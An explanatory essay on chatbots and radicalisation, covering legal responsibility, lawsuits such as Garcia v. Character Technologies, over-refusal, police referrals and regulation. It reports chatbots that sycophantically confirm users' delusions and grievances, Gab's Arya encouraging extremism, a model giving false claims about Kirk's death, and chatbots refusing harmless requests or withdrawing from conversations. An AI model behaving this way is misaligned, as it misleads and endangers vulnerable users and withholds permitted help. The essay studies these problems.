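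In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may not restrict speech on the grounds that it might lead listeners to believe something false, or convince them that a harmful act is worth doing. He reasoned that autonomous people have to judge for themselves what to believe and do, and that a state that hides arguments from them takes over that judgement. He did not extend this protection to speech that gives people the ability to do harm rather than a reason to do it, such as an inventor's simple recipe for nerve gas.

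Scanlon's principle limits what the state may do, so a speaker it protects could still deserve moral blame. The principle is also based on the listener's autonomy, so it could cover a chatbot's words even if the chatbot has no opinions or rights of its own.

### A child, a person in psychosis and a deceived adult

Children can act deliberately, but they are worse than adults at judging advice and resisting pressure. The law can hold a child responsible without clearing anyone else. In England a ten-year-old can be guilty of burglary, and so can the adult who talked him into it. Scanlon's argument also depends on the listener being able to weigh reasons, and a company that knows children use its chatbot can't assume that all of its users can do so.

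A man in psychosis who kills his mother because he thinks she is poisoning him also acts deliberately, but he is not informed, because he is badly wrong about the facts, and he may not be free either. But a diagnosis doesn't settle the matter, because the judge who found Chail psychotic did not think his illness had given him the idea of killing the Queen.

The two theories disagree about deceived adults. A woman who stops taking her blood pressure tablets because a chatbot told her it was safe is sane and free, but doesn't know what she is risking. For Hart and Honoré, her choice does not break the chain of causation, because it was uninformed. Under Scanlon's 1972 principle, the government should disregard the harm, because it came from a false belief. Taken literally, the principle would also protect a company that advertised a useless cancer cure.

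Scanlon came to see this as a flaw. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he concluded that the principle was too strict, partly because it would rule out laws against deceptive advertising. He now weighed the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders instead of treating autonomy as an absolute limit on the state. He counted good conditions for forming beliefs among the audience's interests. On this view, a rule against chatbots that mislead people about medicine could protect those people's autonomy rather than violate it.

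Britain's highest court drew similar lines in *R v Kennedy* (2007), when it quashed a drug supplier's manslaughter conviction because the man who died had chosen to inject himself. The judges noted exceptions for young people, people not fully responsible for their actions, and people who had been deceived. The argument from free choice is therefore strongest when a chatbot convinces a sane, well-informed adult that violence is justified, but few of the documented cases clearly involve such a person.

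### Can more than one person be responsible?

The opposing argument is that a person's free choice to act does not always relieve others of responsibility for their part in what happened. In 1990 a prisoner killed himself in a London police cell after officers, who knew he was a suicide risk, failed to take proper precautions. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), Britain's highest court assumed that he was of sound mind and still held the police liable. They had a duty to guard against exactly this act, so the act could not cancel the duty. The court halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death.

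Negligence law applies this reasoning to designers. A designer can be negligent by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, even if the risk is that someone else will choose to do harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

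Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in a chatbot gives each of a billion users a one-in-ten-million chance per year of killing someone. That comes to about 100 deaths a year. If a precaution would prevent half of them and a court valued each life at $10 million, the precaution would be worth up to $500 million a year, or 50 cents per user. One drawback would be that a more cautious chatbot would withhold some useful answers.

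Foreseeability alone can't make someone responsible, however, or nobody could publish anything upsetting. Jonathan Hall, a barrister who was then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, discusses the case of Darren Osborne in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). Osborne murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017 after becoming obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs. Hall points out that the BBC had no legal duty to consider that a viewer might react this way.

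A chatbot company has more opportunity to prevent harm than a broadcaster does. The BBC could not see Osborne's reaction or change the programme for him, but a chatbot receives the user's replies, and its developer can train it to respond differently to signs of delusion or violent intent. However, the company must decide how the chatbot should respond to millions of people it does not know.

The company cannot pass the blame to the chatbot either. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight, and the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Moffatt had lost only money, and the tribunal did not have to consider whether his free choice to buy a ticket broke the chain of causation.

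### Can a system without intent incite?

Inciting someone normally means trying to get them to do something. The law has no way to treat a chatbot as trying to do anything, so a prosecutor would need to show that a person or company had the required state of mind.

In the United States, the main test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of "revengeance" at a rally. Under this test, the state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In 1973 the court applied the test to a protester who had said the crowd would take the street later, and ruled that the action he described was not imminent.

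The UK offence of encouraging terrorism, in section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, is much broader and covers some praise of past attacks. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) gives the example of posting a picture of the Christchurch gunman and calling him a hero. The maximum sentence for the offence is 15 years.

| | *Brandenburg* test (US) | Encouragement offence (UK) |
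|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intends to produce lawless action | Intends to encourage terrorism, or is reckless about it |
| Timing | The action must be imminent | No limit |
| Audience | Public or private | Members of the public |
| Effect | The speech must be likely to produce the action | Nobody has to be encouraged |

An ordinary chatbot company would almost never meet the American test, because it doesn't want its users to attack anyone. A conversation that builds a grievance over months would probably also fail the imminence requirement. The British offence includes recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent, but it requires a public audience, and most people talk to chatbots in private.

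### Hall on chatbots and terrorism law

Hall calls radicalisation by chatbots the most difficult legal problem he considered. A chatbot can't commit an offence, and a person can't conspire with one. When one user talks to a chatbot and shares none of it, which Hall calls a closed loop, nobody publishes anything to another human being, so the user doesn't commit an encouragement offence, however inflammatory the prompts.

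If a chatbot replies in public, as Grok does on X, its words may reach an audience that the law recognises. But the user who prompted it usually couldn't predict what it would write, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent or recklessness. Hall thinks the developers would not normally count as publishers of the text.

British law deals far better with AI that helps people carry out attacks than with AI that gives them the motive. Someone who uses a chatbot to prepare an attack commits an offence, and so does a developer who builds a model to help terrorists carry out attacks. But if someone designed a chatbot only to radicalise lonely people, Hall concludes that the closed loop between chatbot and user would protect the designer too, because the law against assisting crime requires an offence to assist, and the conversation itself is not one.

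Hall considers makers of general-purpose models too remote from any attack to be liable as terrorists, much like makers of knives. English law sometimes requires people to counteract a danger they have created, as in the case of a man who dropped a cigarette and left the fire to spread. He knows of no court that has applied this duty to a tool for producing speech, and doubts that one would.

If Parliament wants a new law, Hall suggests making it a crime to create or supply a program specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexuality. Britain already has a similar law against supplying hacking tools. Prosecutors wouldn't have to connect the maker to a particular user or attack, and they could prove that a program was designed to stir up hatred more easily than that it was designed to produce the narrow kinds of text that terrorism law covers. The new law might cover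 a chatbot such as Gab's Arya, though British police would find it hard to reach Gab, an American company. It would not cover a mainstream chatbot that encourages a user because it is sycophantic, which is closer to what happened in most of the documented cases.

Hall himself was unsure the problem justified a new offence, since he knew of no chatbot built to radicalise terrorists. He also worried that broad liability would deter researchers. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Mahmood (2025) agreed as Home Secretary to include Hall's recommendation in the government's work on AI legislation. The government also asked Hall to review the encouragement offence, including how it should work online. Hall's term ended in November 2026, and the Home Office appointed Rupert Jones, a former judge, to succeed him.

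### Are a chatbot's words a product?

Bereaved families can sue a company for negligence or for selling a defective product, without having to prove incitement. In many American states, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

American courts have usually refused to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. An appeals court ruled that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but this court distinguished them from the book because it saw a chart as a technical tool, more like a compass. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains something and the chart when someone relies on it to carry out a task.

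*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how legal responsibility applies to chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 and became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, alleging that the app was addictive and presented its characters as real people.

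In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she ruled Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages. She also let the negligence claim continue because she found that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

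Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model, and that its employees had warned in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Conway accepted that Google could have known the product was defective. But at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

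The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between defects and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He is right about some features, such as sycophancy, which is a tendency to produce certain sentences. But the distinction works better for age checks, reporting tools or limits on children's time in the app, since a company could change these without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express.

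### Is it protected speech?

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the whole lawsuit. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* supports their reading of the precedents, citing their argument that courts have consistently dismissed such claims, including claims that speech led a minor to suicide or homicide.

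Conway wrote that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, an argument that resembles Scanlon's because it starts from the listener. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech and that the real question is who is speaking. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises Conway's analysis as cursory.

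Goldman's criticism seems right, but it wouldn't settle the case. Fraud and false advertising also consist of words, and courts punish them. Even if a chatbot's output is speech, judges would still have to decide whether the company can be liable for it.

A company that calls the output its own speech also weakens its defence under Section 230, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. The law clearly covers a false rumour that a user posts on social media, but it fits a chatbot badly because the company's own model writes the answer. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the law for this reason.

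Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify, and appeals courts have disagreed about them. In 2024 one court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and let a lawsuit proceed over the death of a ten-year-old who had seen videos of a dangerous challenge. In 2025 another court ruled that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its algorithm had radicalised Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina.

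### Proving that the chatbot caused the act

A plaintiff usually has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing, and that no intervening act broke the chain of causation. Courts have been reluctant to blame the media for violence. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents of children killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued companies whose games, films and websites the killer had used. An appeals court ruled that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting, and that even if they could have, his decision to kill would have broken the chain.

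American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act too. They made exceptions if the defendant had caused the victim's mental illness or had a duty to look after the person, as a hospital or jail does. Courts have occasionally held people responsible for words alone. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. But Carter knew what her boyfriend was doing at that moment, while an AI company's staff usually don't know what a user is doing.

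Even without these obstacles, statistics alone might not help a family whose relative a chatbot really did harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 people in some group would kill themselves in a year without a chatbot, and 15 would with one. The share of deaths that the chatbot caused is then

(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 1/3

A civil court asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused a particular death. If a chatbot caused five of 15 deaths but no one can tell which five, the chance is only one in three for each family, so all 15 would lose. The chatbot would have to more than double the risk of death before the statistics alone showed that it probably caused any particular one. A chat log can improve a family's chances by showing what their relative believed before and after using the chatbot, so access to the logs is very important.

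### Lawsuits since *Garcia*

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which doesn't bind other judges. An Illinois court had already taken a different view of a similar claim. According to Goldman, it rejected a lawsuit over the addictiveness of the gaming platform Roblox, partly because the First Amendment protects even very engaging speech.

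OpenAI now faces most of the same arguments. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes California lawsuits over suicides and self-harm. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the shooting has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

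The argument that OpenAI could not have known is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its reviewers had read some of the shooter's conversations. Whether it then had a duty to warn is a separate question. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. That duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. A company with hundreds of millions of users has no such relationship with most of them, though it may know more about a user's plans than a therapist would.

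On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over its social media platforms. The states relied heavily on consumer protection law against Meta. If they do the same against OpenAI, they could win by proving that the company misled the public about its product's safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

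## What reduces the risk?

Lawsuits come after the harm, but developers, regulators and the police can try to prevent it by changing what chatbots write, how people use them, what users believe, or whether someone who means to do harm gets the chance.

### Training chatbots to disagree

Developers can train a model not to agree automatically with users. In 2023, Google researchers wrote training examples in which an imaginary user gives an opinion about a claim, and the correct answer is the same whatever the user thinks. Brief fine-tuning on these examples made models less likely to repeat users' opinions. But this method needs questions with known answers, and developers can't know, for example, whether a particular employee's manager is plotting against them.

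A chatbot can also become too sceptical. Some managers do plot against employees, and some people who tell a chatbot that their partner is dangerous are right. The chatbot would do better to ask the employee what else could explain the slights and whether a colleague saw them too, without confirming his theory or telling him that he imagined it.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit suggests that refusing to discuss extremist prompts, as many chatbots do, is not the safest response. Dukić and colleagues sorted the chatbots' answers by type and compared each type's average score on the audit's five-point risk scale.

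| What the chatbot did | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Challenged the claim and added evidence or practical guidance | 1.2 |
| Challenged the claim briefly | 1.4 |
| Withdrew from the discussion | 1.6 |
| Gave other views without rejecting the claim | 1.8 |
| Changed the subject | 1.9 |
| Agreed uncritically | 2.6 |
| Encouraged the user to go further | 4.2 |

Withdrawing didn't reliably end the problem either. After withdrawing, the mainstream chatbots agreed uncritically in their next answer 38% of the time, although they withdrew only 34 times in all. When chatbots challenged a claim, they also acknowledged the user's feelings between a fifth and a third of the time, so they didn't have to be cold to disagree. At its best, Claude recognised where a conversation was heading, suggested constructive things to do and encouraged the user to talk to people he trusted. Dukić and colleagues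 want developers to make this kind of de-escalation a design goal.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look because the same analysts judged both the type of answer and its risk, so an answer that challenged a hateful claim was almost bound to get a low risk score. Also, no real users read the answers. Better evidence that challenging a claim works comes from trials in which chatbots tried to change people's minds.

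Training also doesn't help when a chatbot's maker wants it to radicalise people. Gab's Arya, the worst performer in the audit, became available in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026. The stores could remove it, as they removed Gab's social media app in 2017, but people could still reach it through a web browser.

### Limits on companions and long sessions

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children in Britain are more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that both groups use them for companionship. Some companies have begun to restrict children's use. After eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, asked companion services how they protect under-18s, Character.AI reported that it had limited or planned to limit open-ended chats with its companions. Character.AI and Nomi also reported work on age checks, while Chub AI withdrew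 from Australia or blocked users there.

Age checks have drawbacks. They may require adults to hand over identity documents or a picture of their face, and a teenager who fails one can look for a less careful service. Most of the people in the best-documented cases were also adults, whom age checks don't screen out. Of the six people in the table of documented harms, only Adam Raine was under 18 when the harm occurred.

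In 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest breaks to users, including adults, during long sessions, but there is little public evidence about whether they prevent harm. A break might give someone time to sleep or talk to a friend, but the chatbot's earlier agreement is still in the conversation when they return. Starting a new conversation might help more, but it would not be enough if a memory feature carried the delusion over.

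### Testing whole conversations

Testing chatbots over long conversations can help developers find and fix problems that short tests miss. In the Institute's audit, the number of high-risk answers from mainstream chatbots began to climb at the fourth prompt, so a test that stopped after three would have missed most of the increase. Dukić and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests over long conversations and that companies publish summaries of the results. They also want companies to keep checking samples of real conversations after release, with privacy protections.

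A ten-prompt test is still short compared with the thousands of messages in some delusional users' logs. Longer tests cost more to run, and their results depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves.

The content of the tests matters as well as their length. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that generic safeguards look for obvious names, slogans and explicit calls for violence. They want separate tests for jihadists, far-right extremists and violent misogynists, because each group uses different language and symbols. They also call for AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs. Sharing could help when a banned user moves to another service, but it would also spread mistaken suspicions to every company that received them.

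### Using AI to correct beliefs

After a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiment, researchers tried the method on harder cases. In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Others talked to Claude about working from home, and others only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

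The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale (16%, or 0.64 standard deviations) compared with the conversation about working from home. It lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the bare warning did, which suggests that the arguments caused most of the drop.

More than a month later, 896 of the participants answered another survey, and the researchers estimated that 49% of the effect remained. Among people who had discussed their theory with Claude, about 80% of the drop in belief remained, but the control group had also become less sure by then, so the conversations can't account for all of it.

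Debunking the theories did not change the average participant's opinion of Jews, but it raised the rating of Jews by 7.3 points out of 100 among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable opinion. The conversations reduced belief in the theories less among the most antisemitic participants, who are probably the most important people to reach.

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are old, and a model's training text contains plenty of material against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could talk people out of theories that were only days old. One experiment, with 472 people, followed the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Another, with 1,042 people, followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial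 views about the event. A Gemini model tried to change the minds of some, and debated with a control group whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Compared with the control groups, belief fell by 7.0 points (0.38 standard deviations) in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points (0.37 standard deviations) in the Kirk experiment. These effects were smaller than the one for antisemitic theories, but the conversations still did better than a list of checked facts. When little was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied more on pointing out how much was uncertain and encouraging people to use credible sources.

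It is less clear how long these effects lasted, because the follow-up surveys asked about later events instead of the original theory. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who went through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church.

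The Kirk conversations also had no detectable effect on support for political violence. That support was already low, at about 12 out of 100 in the control group, so it had little room to fall. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. An error like that could convince a suspicious person that the AI was part of a cover-up.

The biggest obstacle is getting believers to talk to a debunking chatbot. Even among paid volunteers in the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking and 3 quit during the debate about pets, which had about half as many participants. The gap almost disappeared in the Kirk experiment. Outside a study, most believers would never start. If one in a hundred agreed to talk and their belief fell by 13 points, the average fall among all believers would be only 0.13 points.

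Rabb and colleagues suggest advertising such chatbots, asking trusted people to recommend them, or building them into search engines and social media. Ordinary chatbots could also respond this way whenever a user brings up a conspiracy theory. The user would already have started the conversation, but could still leave if he disliked the answer.

### Reporting users to the police

A company can tell the police when a conversation suggests that someone is about to hurt another person. OpenAI's reviewers report a user if they find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

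After the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers can now refer someone who has not discussed a target, a method and a time, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary said the company would now report the shooter's original account.

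OpenAI had already loosened its criteria after closing the shooter's account but before the attack. In the letter, it also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, review its automatic detection thresholds and get better at spotting banned users who return. OpenAI had found the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

*佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网 based on *USA Today*'s coverage, describes a later case that shows how a referral can help. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Police arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked the woman. He had started talking to ChatGPT about the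 break-up in March, but local police did not receive his messages until May. He was also harassing her directly, and she had kept screenshots, so the police had evidence that didn't depend on ChatGPT.

Companies can also report users too readily. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes at least nine police reports that Anthropic filed in 2026 about threats to its own staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and the company gave police identifying information about the users even when its security staff doubted the threats.

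### How many false alarms?

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in OpenAI's counts of psychosis, because attackers are much rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them will commit a serious attack this year. The detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

attackers flagged = 50 × 0.9 = 45

others flagged ≈ 500,000,000 × 0.001 = 500,000

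Only about one flag in 11,000 would identify someone who was going to attack. If human reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms but also a fifth of the real attackers, the company would report 36 attackers and 5,000 other people, so about one report in 140 would be correct.

If reviewers used a looser threshold, dismissing only 98% of the false alarms and 5% of the attackers, they would report about seven more attackers and 5,000 more people who weren't going to attack anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those 5,000 people. Some may be stalking or threatening someone, and a visit from the police could help. Others may be novelists, or people in a mental health crisis for whom an armed officer at the door is dangerous.

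Privacy also matters for safety. If people expect a company to report them, they may stop telling its chatbot about violent thoughts. Many of them would never act on those thoughts and might have taken the chatbot's advice to get help. People with serious plans can run a model on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

In practice, OpenAI reports far fewer people than the invented company does. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). At that pace, it would report roughly one in a million of its weekly users each year. But OpenAI gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that there is no baseline for the figure. Judging the policy requires knowing how many referrals police found to be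 justified. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

Human review is also a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Loosening the criteria for flagging messages without adding reviewers could make urgent cases harder to find.

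Instead of doing nothing or calling the police, a company could direct a user to a counsellor or a service that helps people leave extremism. Dukić and colleagues recommend such options for less urgent cases, along with a narrow legal definition of when a company may or must contact the authorities. They note that closing an account leaves the person's grievance in place. OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence would also leave the grievance in place unless it connects the user with help.

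### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

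The ban applies if the distortion is either the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't avoid the ban by saying it didn't intend the result. It is uncertain whether ordinary sycophancy counts as a purposefully manipulative technique. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or poverty. Most chatbots not covered by these bans fall into the Act's lower-risk categories, and Dukić and colleagues note that the main duties there concern transparency.

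California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a company's violation of the law can sue. These rules are easy to check, but they address suicide and self-harm much more directly than delusions or violent grievances.

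Britain's Online Safety Act leaves out many standalone chatbots because, as Dukić and colleagues point out, Parliament designed it mainly for services where users share material with each other. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) describes how a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok led the government to promise to close this gap. Ofcom could investigate X over those images but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

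The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given the government the power to extend the law, but the government has not yet used it. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations will follow later that year. Companies could then face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

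The proposals cover illegal content, such as encouragement of suicide. But a chatbot that spends months agreeing with a man that his neighbours are spying on him may never write anything illegal. Dukić and colleagues want the rules to cover harm that builds up over a conversation, but regulators would find such harm much harder to define than a banned kind of text.

*2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published on the website of Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, argues that the risks justify legislation even though the science is still developing. One reason it gives is that laws can force companies to share information researchers need to find out how chatbots affect people.

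### How AI companies treat manipulation

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

| Company | Persuasion in its safety framework | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed as a tracked risk in April 2025 | Behaviour guidelines for its models, limits on political campaigning, investigations of misuse |
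| Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 | Policies on prohibited uses |
| Anthropic | No separate threshold in its 2025 policy | Usage rules, and a written constitution that tells Claude not to manipulate people |

Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments are part of the company's effort to measure this. OpenAI relies more on how its models behave and on catching people who misuse them. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments.

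A threshold commits a company to act before it releases a dangerous model. But a chatbot doesn't need to be unusually persuasive to agree with someone repeatedly. GPT-4o could have passed a test for mass manipulation and still told a delusional user that he was right. Rules about everyday behaviour are more relevant to that problem, if the company tests whether its models follow them.

### Free speech and over-refusal

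Adults are entitled to read extreme ideas and make up their own minds. A government that requires chatbots to rebut certain beliefs has to decide which beliefs are false, and some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. These are strong objections to laws that dictate a chatbot's opinions, but much weaker objections to rules that make companies test their chatbots in long conversations, publish the results or remind children to take a break, because none of these involves telling people what to think.

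Companies are free to decide what their chatbots say, but a few companies' chatbots now answer questions from more than a billion people. Companies may also disagree about whether a reply is de-escalation or political bias. Dukić and colleagues want Britain to make companies disclose the goals and standing instructions they give their chatbots. Outsiders could then check whether a chatbot challenges extremists of every kind or only its owner's opponents.

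Over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, is a more practical problem. OpenAI is restricting what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A historian or a teacher will get less detail than before, even when it is available elsewhere online. OpenAI could reasonably reply that few lessons need such details, but developers should still measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. Researchers have built tests for this from harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program.

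Refusing to answer can also make people less safe. Someone whose question ChatGPT refuses can ask Arya instead, when they might have stayed and heard an objection if ChatGPT had answered seriously.
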